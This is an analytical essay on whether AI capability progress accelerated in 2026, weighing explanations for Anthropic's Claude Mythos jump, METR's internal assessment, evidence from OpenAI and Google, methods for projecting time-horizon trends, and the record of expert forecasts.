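A forecaster who waits for more records may need most of a year to confirm a speed-up, and still won't know whether it will last. That depends on the cause. A company that has just found a better way to train models may have a year or two of quick gains ahead, but one that got its jump by putting several years' worth of spending into a single enormous model may not have any more quick gains to come.

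### Five possible causes

| Cause | What later scores do | What else should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Fall back to the old line | Nothing |
| One developer catching up | Rise more slowly once it has caught up | The overall frontier hardly speeds up |
| An unusually large training run | Stay higher, but rise at the old rate | Training compute jumps, and probably the price |
| A new method scaled up from a low base | Rise quickly for a year or two, then more slowly | The method takes a growing share of compute |
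| AI speeding up AI research | Keep rising quickly, perhaps faster and faster | Every developer with good AI agents speeds up |

Several of these causes can happen at once, and a temporary cause can hide a lasting one. For example, a company might catch up with its rivals by copying their new method, and use AI to copy it sooner.

### The Mythos jump

Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6, and gave it only to selected organisations because it was so good at hacking. On the AECI, Anthropic's own capability index, it scored 5.8 points above the trend line for the company's earlier leading models. That line had been rising by 13.6 points a year, so Mythos arrived about five months ahead of the trend.

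Anthropic then compared the rates of progress before and after a breakpoint. The later rate was 1.86 times the earlier one with the breakpoint at one earlier model, and 4.28 times with the breakpoint at the next. Most of that difference comes from spreading the same jump, 5.8 points above the old trend, over a longer or shorter period. Over six months, the old trend would have added 6.8 points, so the jump brings the gain to 12.6, or 1.9 times as much. Over a month and a half, the old trend would have added only 1.7 points, so the same jump brings the gain to 7.5, or 4.4 times as much. Neither ratio was therefore a good guide to how fast Anthropic would improve after Mythos.

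Claude Opus 4.7, a smaller model that came out soon after Mythos, scored only one point above the old trend line, which is within the normal error. This fits the idea that Mythos did so well because of its size. It is weak evidence against the idea that AI had begun to speed up Anthropic's research, because the company had probably done most of the work on Opus 4.7 before Mythos could help.

In June 2026, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* examined the hacking claims separately. It found a real jump in Mythos' ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. Mythos was now ahead of the trend on a second kind of test, which made a lucky score less likely. But after a one-time jump of seven months, progress could still continue at the old rate.

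### Todd's explanations and what became of them

In spring 2026, Todd set out four explanations for the jump. First, it could be a fluke, or Anthropic could have caught up after lagging on the ECI. Second, the company might have increased its training compute by an unusual amount, which would bring future gains forward but could not continue at the same rate. Third, AI might be learning general skills for long tasks, so that each advance made the next one easier. Fourth, AI might have made Anthropic's researchers so productive that they were now progressing three times as fast. Todd thought the first two explanations were the most plausible.

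One piece of evidence that Anthropic was catching up with the industry was stronger than Todd realised. Mythos looked about four months ahead of trend on Anthropic's index but roughly on trend on an estimated version of the public ECI, and Todd wondered which index to trust. A reader pointed out that both estimates came from the same Anthropic scores. Somebody had converted them to the ECI's scale to compare Mythos with models from OpenAI and Google. Mythos was therefore far ahead of Anthropic's past trend but close to the industry's, as one would expect of a company catching up.

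Another reader objected to the third explanation, pointing out that a junior programmer who can handle tasks of several weeks is worse than a senior one at planning a project of several years. If general skills for long tasks were all that mattered, the two would be about equally good at it. The objection is reasonable, though AI may not learn in the same order as people.

Todd rejected the fourth explanation because he judged the effect too small. In February, Anthropic's researchers gave a median estimate that Opus 4.6 made them twice as productive, and they later gave an average estimate of four times for Mythos. Todd preferred an estimate of 1.6 times from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Research also needs computing power for experiments, so making researchers 1.6 times as productive would make AI progress only about 1.2 times as fast.

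Todd also named five things to watch over the following three months. Naming them in advance was good practice, because it is too easy to explain a trend afterward. But most of the five turned out to be poor tests.

The first was whether Mythos would reach about six hours on METR's time horizon at 80% success. METR added an early version of the model in May, but the model's abilities exceeded what the task set could measure. The 80% horizon is lower than the 50% horizon, so this limit affects it less, but both come from the same fitted curve.

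The second was whether the next one or two big releases would score above the ECI trend, and they did not clearly do so. Public records up to June fit either a modest speed-up or none, and GPT-6 Astra later scored about what the trend predicted.

Todd also asked whether Anthropic's revenue would keep growing at its faster rate and whether the price of computing power would keep rising. Neither answer could have told us much about the pace of AI progress. In the first quarter of 2026 Anthropic's revenue grew at an annualised rate of 81 times, which Todd thought it could not sustain because there weren't enough chips. A slowdown in revenue growth could therefore reflect a chip shortage rather than slower research. Rental prices for AI chips had risen 30% in four months, after years of falling about 30% a year, but any boom in demand would raise them, whether or not AI was improving faster.

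Several people tried to produce better estimates of how much AI helps researchers, and they reached different conclusions. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, started from Anthropic's statement that its engineers were merging eight times as much code per day. Every economic model Kwa tried implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagreed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considered a true fourfold gain in productivity very unlikely, but estimated that such a gain would make AI progress about 1.75 times as fast.

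By the end of Todd's three months, the public evidence still fitted a jump without a lasting speed-up.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November, changed the argument because it covered the company's unreleased models and drew on internal evidence. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time employees worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. The team held about fifteen interviews and studied data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

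The main estimate was the 1.9-fold speed-up on the AECI (1.5 to 2.8, or 1.1 to 2.9 with other methods). When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up was 1.4-fold. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier scores were too low, some of the 1.9-fold speed-up isn't real.

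A fluke usually shrinks as more results arrive, but this estimated speed-up grew. Mowshowitz notes that the estimate was at least 1.5 times about six weeks before the report, and the newest internal models helped raise it to 1.9. Those models stayed well above the old trend line, so neither chance nor a single jump at Mythos can easily explain the whole pattern.

In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), LessWrong user dprkay redrew METR's chart with both a jump at Mythos and a change of slope. The slope then increased by a factor of only 1.63, or 1.69 if the change began ten weeks after an early version of Mythos became available. The combination fitted the data quite well. dprkay's best guess is that progress in much of 2026 was about 1.5 times as fast as before and has reached double the earlier pace only recently.

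METR was confident that the speed-up did not come from faster growth in training compute. This is strong evidence that Anthropic did not just start increasing its spending on bigger models more quickly, but it does not rule out a single large increase at Mythos. dprkay suggests Mythos may have been on the compute trend while Opus 4.7 and its successor were below it.

METR also guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI. If Anthropic is now progressing twice as fast as before, then without AI it would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR called the guess substantially uncertain and thought other factors had probably helped start the acceleration in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life".

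The public can't check the 80% because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The remaining evidence is mixed. By dprkay's count, two of the eleven researchers quoted in the report mentioned hiring, one of them as the biggest factor. Another favoured an explanation that didn't involve AI, which Anthropic redacted. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

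Readers have to decide how far to trust people who have seen evidence that nobody else can see. METR's staff had not expected to find a large speed-up, so they probably weren't just confirming what they already believed. Their judgement therefore deserves a good deal of weight, but it covers only one company.

### How much AI would have to help

Cotra worked backwards from METR's estimate to see how much AI would have to speed up Anthropic's researchers. A model's ability depends on how much compute goes into its training and how efficiently the training uses it, and researchers improve only the efficiency. If each contributes half of normal progress, efficiency must improve three times as fast to double the overall pace, because compute still contributes one part and efficiency now contributes three, making four parts instead of two. If efficiency contributes two-thirds of normal progress,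 it must improve 2.5 times as fast.

Finding more efficient methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model that gives them equal weight,

speed-up in discoveries = √(speed-up in researchers' work)

Researchers would therefore have to work about six to nine times as fast. Cotra widens this range to between four and nine times, because AI may not have caused the whole speed-up. Researchers also make the easiest discoveries first, so the remaining ones are harder after months of faster progress, and Cotra suggests that the necessary figure may now be about ten. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about twelve, which makes ten less implausible than it sounds.

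The agreement is not very strong evidence, because staff have previously overestimated how much AI helps them and Cotra's figure depends on METR's estimate being right. If Anthropic's true speed-up is 1.4 times, and efficiency again contributes half of normal progress, then efficiency has to improve 1.8 times as fast and researchers have to work only about three times as fast.

If discoveries keep getting harder, AI has to help researchers more every year just to keep progress at twice the old rate. Progress sped up by AI is therefore unlikely to stay at exactly that rate. The speed-up could grow if models improve quickly enough, or fade if they don't.

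### One speed-up per company

After METR's report came out, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offered a simpler explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a comment thread running since that year. The 2024 speed-up was specific to OpenAI, and Anthropic's models show no such change that year. Their speed-up came in late 2025, was also about twofold, and is visible in the public ECI without any internal models.

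On this account, each company sped up once. The frontier rose by about 8 points a year before 2024 and has risen at a rate of 17 or 18 points a year since October 2025, so its pace has roughly doubled. If reasoning models had doubled the industry's pace in 2024 and AI researchers had doubled it again in 2025, the pace should have quadrupled. Perhaps Anthropic has only now got the benefit of training reasoning models on a large scale, as OpenAI did a year earlier.

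This also explains METR's lower figure for all developers. Anthropic was improving slightly faster than OpenAI before either company sped up, so it would still be improving faster after both rates doubled. When Anthropic took the lead, the frontier was already advancing quickly and began advancing slightly faster.

The timing is a problem, though, because Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, eight months before its trend changed. The large-scale training that nostalgebraist is talking about may have started later, but outsiders don't know when Anthropic did it or how much compute it used.

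The timing also fits poorly with the theory that AI caused the speed-up. As dprkay points out, later models should improve only some time after a helpful model is released, since training takes time and researchers must learn to use their new tools. The speed-up began before Mythos existed, so if AI caused it, the cause would have to be Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, or even weaker models.

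METR partly answers nostalgebraist. It accepts that other factors helped start the acceleration, and its 80% refers to what is keeping progress fast now. Both could be right if reasoning training began the speed-up and AI assistance now sustains it, but one cause would have had to fade about as fast as the other grew, which would be a coincidence. Nothing in the public scores favors this explanation over nostalgebraist's, so the case for it depends on the evidence that Anthropic redacted.

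### OpenAI and Google

If AI agents can double the pace of research at Anthropic, they should have a noticeable effect at other companies too. Grendel1209 therefore argues that OpenAI's figures count against METR's conclusion. OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's, and its researchers' use of coding agents had risen roughly tenfold since July, yet each researcher was running hardly any more experiments. OpenAI's agents might be worse than Anthropic's at this particular work, but that explanation wouldn't support the view that all companies will speed up together.

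A few days later, OpenAI published data that seemed to support a dramatic acceleration. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by the company's chief scientist, disclosed its progress on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted a bent line to the results for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. The loss had been falling by about 0.022 a year, but since February 2026 it had fallen by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. At that rate, six months brings as much improvement as three and a half years did before.

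*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers a less exciting explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model that ended this period, in about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. Once the company had fixed its problems, it could apply all that research at once and then use computing power that it hadn't been able to use well before. If this is right, the old rate was unusually slow, the new rate comes from clearing a backlog, and loss should fall more slowly once the backlog runs out. gw doesn't claim to know that this is true, only that it's the explanation to beat. It deserves that status because it requires nothing that people in the industry didn't already believe.

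The sevenfold change in pretraining loss didn't produce a break in the ECI. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article in Swedish, describes a note of 5 December in which METR offers a hypothesis about why. Models may differ in how well they use a long stretch of written reasoning, so a model that is better at predicting text may not be equally better at solving problems. Someone who saw only the loss data would have concluded that OpenAI was improving much faster than before, but the ECI showed it roughly on its usual trend.

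According to Decrypt, Google DeepMind's internal capability index had been rising at a steady rate when the company reported in October that its research had not sped up significantly. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company credited to more compute and organisational investment. That explanation would make the high score an example of what a large training run can do.

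A month later, in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the company, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). This sounds quite different from the October report, but the two statements don't strictly contradict each other. AI could be doing a lot of the work without speeding up the whole process, for instance if discoveries are getting harder and AI is making up the difference. Things may also have changed within the month. But the October report should count for more, because it was based on a measured trend and the later remark on an executive's impression.

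If Google's index is right, AI assistance has not yet doubled the pace of research everywhere. It may have done so only at Anthropic, where the coding agents may be better or staff may use them more effectively. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) reports an early answer of "No" from a test called InnovationEval. This is compatible with METR's estimate, because AI can speed up research without being able to do it alone, but it suggests that people still do the most important part.

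### Whether the gains from reinforcement learning will run out

A new training method can improve models very quickly while companies are still spending little on it. For example, much of the gain in capability from GPT-4o to o3 came from reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that the two models had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

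Progress from the method slows once it uses most of a company's training compute. Suppose a company uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning, and its total training compute grows fourfold each year. It can increase reinforcement learning fortyfold in a year and still use only 10% of the total. If it does so again the next year, reinforcement learning will use all of the company's training compute, and after that it can grow only fourfold a year. If every tenfold increase brings the same gain, the method brought 1.6 such gains a year before reaching the limit and will bring 0.6 a year afterwards. Real companies would reach the limit a little earlier, since they also need compute for pretraining.

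According to Epoch AI, companies including OpenAI and Anthropic said in early 2025 that they could keep scaling reinforcement learning at that rate for only one or two more years. On these grounds, *METR Time Horizons* forecast in early 2026 that growth in time horizons, then about tenfold a year, would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute.

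Progress hasn't slowed so far. METR's November estimate of a 3.6-month doubling time also works out to about tenfold growth a year. The forecast has another year to run, but the limit that companies described should have begun to affect them by now. dprkay thinks reinforcement learning's share of compute is already very high and perhaps can't double again.

The forecaster may have been right that gains from reinforcement learning would slow, but wrong that overall progress would slow with them. In 2024 pretraining was in trouble, and reinforcement learning kept progress going. In 2026 OpenAI got pretraining working again, and Anthropic built a larger class of model. Those improvements could easily have hidden slower gains from reinforcement learning. A forecaster who predicts a slowdown because one source of progress is running out needs a reason to think nothing will replace it, and there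 were already rumours of larger models. Still, companies have replaced a failing source only once or twice in this short record, so it would be rash to assume they always will.

If nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic began rapidly scaling reinforcement learning about a year after OpenAI, then by the same argument Anthropic's gains should start to slow in 2027 unless it finds another source of progress.

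### What would settle the question

The most useful public evidence will come from companies other than Anthropic. If nostalgebraist's theory is right, OpenAI should not speed up a second time, because it already got the gains from starting to train reasoning models. If AI is speeding up research in general, OpenAI's scores should rise well above their post-2024 trend as its agents improve. A clear second speed-up at OpenAI or Google in 2027, without a matching jump in training compute, would be strong evidence for METR's view. If only Anthropic keeps moving at the new pace, either catching up or better internal tools could still explain it.

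The rate of improvement in Anthropic's own models is also evidence. The AECI would rise about 7 points in six months at the old rate and about 14 at the recent rate. If the gains drop back to 7 while the company's use of AI keeps growing, AI was probably not the main cause of the speed-up. If they rise well above 14, a delayed benefit from reasoning training becomes an unlikely explanation, because it predicts a slowdown. This test depends on Anthropic continuing to publish scores for internal models. With public releases alone, the same evidence might take a year longer to appear.

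Pretraining loss can now help separate the causes, because it does not depend on reinforcement learning. Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). If capability scores keep rising quickly while loss falls slowly, the gains are coming from later stages of training. If loss keeps falling fast at OpenAI through 2027, gw's backlog theory will look weak, because two years of stored-up research can't last indefinitely.

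The best direct test would be for a company to give its newest models to some randomly chosen research teams a few months before the others, then compare how much each team improved a standard training method with the same amount of compute. This would slow the company down somewhat, and the teams without the models would complain, but it would take no more than a few months. A single experiment would not show how long the speed-up would last, but repeating it with each new model would show whether AI's contribution was growing fast enough to keep up with the increasing difficulty of the research.

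## Projecting a trend forward

Nobody has run that experiment, so forecasters have to project the trend without knowing what is driving it. The arithmetic is easy, but choosing which trend to use and how far to extend it is harder, because the same measurements fit several very different futures.

### Two doubling times

At the beginning of 2026, the best models had a 50% time horizon of about 5 hours. Forecasters could extend the trend using either the long-run doubling time of 7 months or the more recent one of 4.3 months.

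| | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4.3 months | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one year | 16 hours | 35 hours | 2.1 |
| After two years | 54 hours | 239 hours | 4.4 |
| After three years | 177 hours | 1,656 hours | 9.4 |

The faster trend has about one more doubling each year, so the ratio between the two forecasts doubles roughly every 11 months. An error in the starting point changes every forecast by the same factor, however far ahead it looks. If the true horizon in January was 10 hours instead of 5, every number in the table doubles, and the models reach any given level only one doubling time sooner. The two errors matter about equally for a forecast one year ahead, but the growth rate matters much more for a forecast three years ahead.

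### Four curves through the same points

Both columns assume that the doubling time stays constant. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a Bayesian reanalysis of METR's results, tested four possible shapes for the growth of AI ability. Time horizons keep doubling at a steady rate on the linear curve, while each doubling comes sooner than the last on the quadratic curve. A power law allows doublings to speed up or slow down, and a saturating curve levels off at a ceiling.

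The four curves fit the existing data about equally well, but their forecasts are far apart. The table gives the average date at which each curve reaches a 50% horizon of one month or 125 years, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Curve | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
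| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

The linear and quadratic curves give dates 10 months apart for one-month tasks and 31 months apart for 125-year tasks. These dates seem to be based on a calendar month of about 730 hours. A working month is about 167 hours, and the linear curve would reach that about nine months earlier.

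These intervals understate the true uncertainty because the analysis treats how long each task takes a human as exactly known. The author also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date. The data hardly changed the author's initial guess at that date, so they contain almost no information about it.

METR's argument for steady doubling comes from comparing three curves on models released from 2019 to March 2025. An exponential, which means steady doubling, fit much better than a straight line in hours or a hyperbola. This doesn't contradict the reanalysis, because METR did not test the quadratic or the power law, and most of the recent fast growth came later. A METR researcher replied to the reanalysis that the older models should help tell the curves apart, and guessed that steady doubling or a slightly faster power law would fit best. With the older models added, the four curves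 still fit about equally well, though no single smooth curve fit the 2024 speed-up well.

Steady doubling is therefore a sensible default. It is the simplest curve that has worked so far, but that is weak evidence about 2029.

### Why an S-curve hides its ceiling

Growth that starts out exponential often ends up as an S-curve, which rises steeply and then levels off. METR does not fit one to its data, partly because there has been no sign of a slowdown and partly because the early results can't show where the ceiling is. If E is the horizon that steady doubling would give and K is the ceiling, the standard S-curve gives

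horizon = E / (1 + E/K)

As long as E is much smaller than K, this divides E by a number barely above 1. The table compares steady doubling every 4.3 months, starting from 5 hours, with two S-curves. One has a ceiling of 1,000 hours, about six months of work, and the other has a ceiling of 100,000 hours, about 50 years of work.

| Months from January 2026 | Steady doubling | Ceiling of 1,000 hours | Ceiling of 100,000 hours |
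|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 hours | 5 hours | 5 hours |
| 13 | 40 hours | 38 hours | 40 hours |
| 24 | 250 hours | 200 hours | 249 hours |
| 33 | 1,000 hours | 500 hours | 990 hours |
| 41 | 4,000 hours | 800 hours | 3,846 hours |

After 13 months, the two forecasts differ by only about 4%, even though one ceiling is a hundred times as high as the other. That difference is too small to detect. In a March research note, METR (2026) estimated that the choice of tasks alone often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. A slightly low score for the latest model could make the ceiling look very close, while a slightly high one could make it look thousands of times higher.

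A trend that hasn't slowed may still have a ceiling, and fitting an S-curve to it doesn't show where that ceiling is. Evidence about a ceiling has to come from something other than the trend data, such as the supply of chips or money.

### The dispute over 80% success

The reanalysis also claimed that METR's 80% horizons were roughly ten times too long. Tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty, so there are two ways to define an 80% horizon. The typical horizon is the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time on a task of average difficulty. The marginal horizon is the length at which it succeeds on 80% of all attempts, including those at unusually hard tasks. Anyone giving a model a random task needs the marginal figure. For what was probably Claude Opus 4.5, METR's figure was 42 minutes, while the reanalysis put the typical horizon at about 110 minutes and the marginal one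 at about 5.

The author had assumed that METR was calculating the typical horizon. METR's staff replied that their method was closer to the marginal one, because they fit the curve to all attempts at tasks of a given length, both hard and easy. The author withdrew the description but doubted that METR's figure was marginal either.

A statistician who works with METR had built a similar Bayesian model and agreed that the marginal definition was the right one. But that model gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's, while the reanalysis gave horizons a tenth as long. The statistician guessed that the results differed because the reanalysis mixed measured task lengths with estimated ones. If someone badly underestimates how long a task takes, the task will look unusually hard for its length. Enough bad estimates make tasks of the same length seem to vary more in difficulty than they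 do, which shortens the marginal horizon.

The exchange shows that the 80% figures depend heavily on the statistical model, but it is not a good reason to divide them by ten. For forecasts, the choice of statistical model mainly shifts the dates. The author says the shift is no more than about a year, which is roughly true for the quadratic and power-law curves. On the linear curve, though, the one-month date moves by 20 months, from February 2029 to October 2030.

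### The long-run trend or the recent one

The long-run trend is more stable. When METR (2026) switched to its new tasks, the doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, partly because METR did not retest the oldest models, while the more recent figure fell. But a long record is misleading if the pace has changed. Soon after GPT-5 came out, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Each yearly figure comes from only a few models, but the doubling time gets shorter each time.

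By January 2026, Epoch AI's first test had also provided evidence that a speed-up in 2024 was fairly likely, so a forecaster could reasonably give the recent trend about three-quarters of the weight.

Cotra's January forecast for the end of 2026 had a median of 24 hours, with a 60% chance of a figure between 15 and 40. That gave the recent trend about half the weight, because 24 hours is almost exactly midway, counted in doublings, between the 16 hours of the long-run trend and the 35 of the recent one. In March, after the result for Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra raised the guess to more than 100 hours, if anyone could measure it.

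In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported a horizon of one working week, or about 40 hours, so Cotra's January median was too low by about 0.7 doublings. Cotra's March guess is too high by at least 1.3 doublings, unless the horizon jumps sharply in the last weeks of the year. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks, but the March guess still seems to have missed by more than the January forecast it corrected.

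The January range was also rather narrow. It ended only slightly above the recent trend, which left little room for bad measurements or another speed-up. A wider range could have allowed for four sources of error, each with a standard deviation of about half a doubling:

- the choice between the two growth rates, which are about one doubling a year apart
- the measurement of the starting horizon, which could be wrong by a factor of two
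- the measurement of the final horizon, for the same reason
- another change of pace during the year, where half a doubling is a guess

If these errors are independent, the combined standard deviation is √(4 × 0.5²), or one doubling. With three-quarters of the weight on the recent trend, the median is 29 hours. The result then has a 60% chance of falling between 16 and 51 hours, and a 90% chance of falling between 9 and 90. The median has moved by only five hours, but the range now allows for results far from it.

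Cotra's January forecast for the ECI was 169, three points above the best score Lee reported in the autumn, 166. At Epoch AI's original rate of five points per doubling, that is an error of 0.6 doublings, nearly as large as the gap between 24 hours and 40, though it looks much smaller.

### What could bend the curve

Money is the easiest limit to estimate. Nvidia's revenue is now running at about $460 billion a year. If it kept doubling every year, it would reach about $15 trillion in five years, roughly half the size of the US economy today. Spending on chips therefore can't keep growing this fast for much more than five years, and investors may lose patience sooner.

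Power plants and chip factories take years to build. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that power and chip production would limit training most through 2030, but would still let training compute keep growing about fourfold a year, enough for a training run about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's. It also estimated that developers would use up the stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032. Both estimates are now old. The shortage of text probably matters least for programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works best, and more for work that depends on judgement.

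These limits would probably slow progress without stopping it. If compute accounts for half of normal progress, halving the growth in compute would slow progress by a quarter, or somewhat more because experiments need compute too.

Automated research could instead speed up the trend. The table starts at 5 hours in January 2026, follows the recent trend for one year, and then varies the pace in the second. Its last two rows roughly match METR's disputed estimates of the speed-up for all developers and for Anthropic alone.

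| Pace in the second year | Horizon in January 2028 |
|---|---|
| Half as fast, because compute stops growing | 91 hours |
| A quarter slower, because compute grows half as fast | 148 hours |
| Unchanged | 239 hours |
| 1.4 times as fast | 519 hours |
| Twice as fast | 1,656 hours |

Over two years, halving the pace removes 1.4 doublings, while doubling it adds 2.8. Unless slowdowns are considerably more likely than speed-ups, the range of a two-year forecast should therefore extend further above its median than below it.

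Measuring ability by task length could also make the trend steepen. Cotra points out that very few tasks take a year in the way that fixing a simple bug takes an hour. Most big software projects consist of smaller pieces that a team can divide among its members. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some of them might manage the project while others did the pieces, and the measured horizon could rise sharply without a similar jump in ability. Cotra doubts that this would work completely, because dividing up a six-month project well might itself be a two-month task.

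Something like this may already be happening with work that is easy to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that, by the end of 2026, 50% horizons would reach years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, but that horizons at 90% reliability would be only hours or days. A forecast that doesn't specify the kind of task and the success rate could be right for some tasks or success rates and wrong for others.

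Projections that assume accelerating progress can also far exceed results on ordinary work. Naam compared OpenAI's internal results with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which progress keeps speeding up. At 80% success, the scenario's horizons were 111 times as long as OpenAI's. That ratio was more than three times the one for horizons estimated from METR's trend. Neither projection was about OpenAI's internal tasks, so the comparison doesn't refute the scenario, but it is a reason not to read the scenario's horizons as a forecast of what agents will do in a typical workplace.

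### How far to carry a trend

A reasonable rule is to project a trend forward for about half as long as it has already held, counting from the last suspected change of pace. The trend will end sooner than that only if the forecaster has come across it in the last third of its life. If the forecaster arrives at a random moment, the chance of that is one in three, so the trend has a two-thirds chance of lasting through the projection. If the projection is instead as long as the trend has already held, that chance falls to one half.

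How far a forecaster can project a trend depends on whether they count from its start or from the last suspected change in pace. In August 2025, a forecaster who counted from 2019 could have carried the seven-month doubling time forward for three years. After 15 months, that forecast was too low by a factor of about four. METR had already suggested in March 2025 that the pace had changed in 2024, and counting from 2024 would have allowed a projection of less than a year.

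The current trend dates from about April 2024, so in December 2026 the rule allows projecting it about 16 more months, to spring 2028. Starting from 40 hours in November 2026, horizons would by then reach about 200 hours at the long-run rate, 500 hours if they double every 4.3 months, and 900 hours if they double every 3.6 months, METR's latest figure. If the whole industry sped up again in October 2025, the rule allows projecting only about seven months ahead.

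A forecaster should end the projection earlier if the measure is about to reach its maximum, as when a percentage score nears 100, or if a known source of growth is about to run out. It can be reasonable to project further ahead for chip supply or power, because companies have to order equipment and start building years in advance. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, treats trends in compute and investment as some of the more informative inputs to a forecast.

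A short or indirect record deserves much less trust, even if the trend line looks smooth. Researchers measured the length of problem that models could solve without writing out their reasoning. From data up to April 2026, they predicted that this length would reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In September, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimated that the new model was probably already at 15 to 40 minutes. The test had become too easy, so this estimate depends on ten invented benchmarks on which the researchers assumed the model would score zero. But even the low end of their wider range, 8 minutes, was above the 7 minutes they had expected models might pass by 2028.

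Beyond the limit, a few scenarios are more useful than a single date. Sarma and colleagues recommend preparing for several futures and deciding in advance what evidence would require rethinking those plans. One example they give of such evidence is an AI system that can complete software projects of several weeks on its own. METR's November result is one doubling short of two working weeks, but that is at 50% success and on tasks much tidier than most real projects.

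## Who has forecast AI well, and who has not

Most people rely on other people's forecasts of AI progress rather than fitting a trend to METR's data themselves. Enough of those forecasts have now reached their target dates that we can compare them with what happened.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The best record of what different groups expected comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025. Its 339 experts include 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The panel also has about 1,400 members of the American public and 60 superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts, mainly on geopolitical questions. Most of the superforecasters earned the title by finishing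 in the top 2% of a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency.

About once a month, panellists answer five or six questions about topics such as benchmark scores, electricity use and AI at work. They give a probability for each yes-or-no question. For a quantity, they usually give a low estimate, a high estimate and a median, which they think the result is equally likely to be above or below. The organisers decide in advance how they will settle each question, and pay more for accurate answers. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, and the median superforecaster spent 90.

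People who agree to join such a panel may differ from those who decline. Among the experts who answered, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement with a long-standing interest in AI risk, compared with 14% of those invited. Only 8% worked at a leading AI lab, compared with 18% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for these differences, and the results hardly changed. But reweighting can't correct for the possibility that lab employees who know about unreleased models are the least free to use that knowledge in their answers.

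Differences between the experts account for 51% of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own stated uncertainty accounts for the other 49%. Asking a single expert, however eminent, is therefore a poor way to learn what experts as a group think.

One of the panel's most quotable results is hard to interpret. The average expert gave a 23% chance to rapid AI progress by 2030 and a 28% chance to slow progress. But the organisers had asked which description the average panellist would choose in 2030, rather than asking about progress directly. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal argues that many respondents probably misread such a long and complicated question. A panellist could also expect rapid progress but doubt that the others would call it that. The institute changed its wording but maintains that the main findings stand.

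### Forecasts beside results

Benjamin Todd joined the panel in August 2025. In October 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared the panel's forecasts and Todd's own with what had happened by then. The table combines that review with the panel's reports. FrontierMath consists of problems that might take a mathematics PhD student several days, and LiveCodeBench Pro consists of difficult programming-contest problems.

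| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score by 2030 | Experts 75%, public 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best LiveCodeBench Pro score by the end of 2026 | Well below 23% on average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
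| Share of US work assisted by AI at the end of 2025 | Mostly about 4% | 5.7% |

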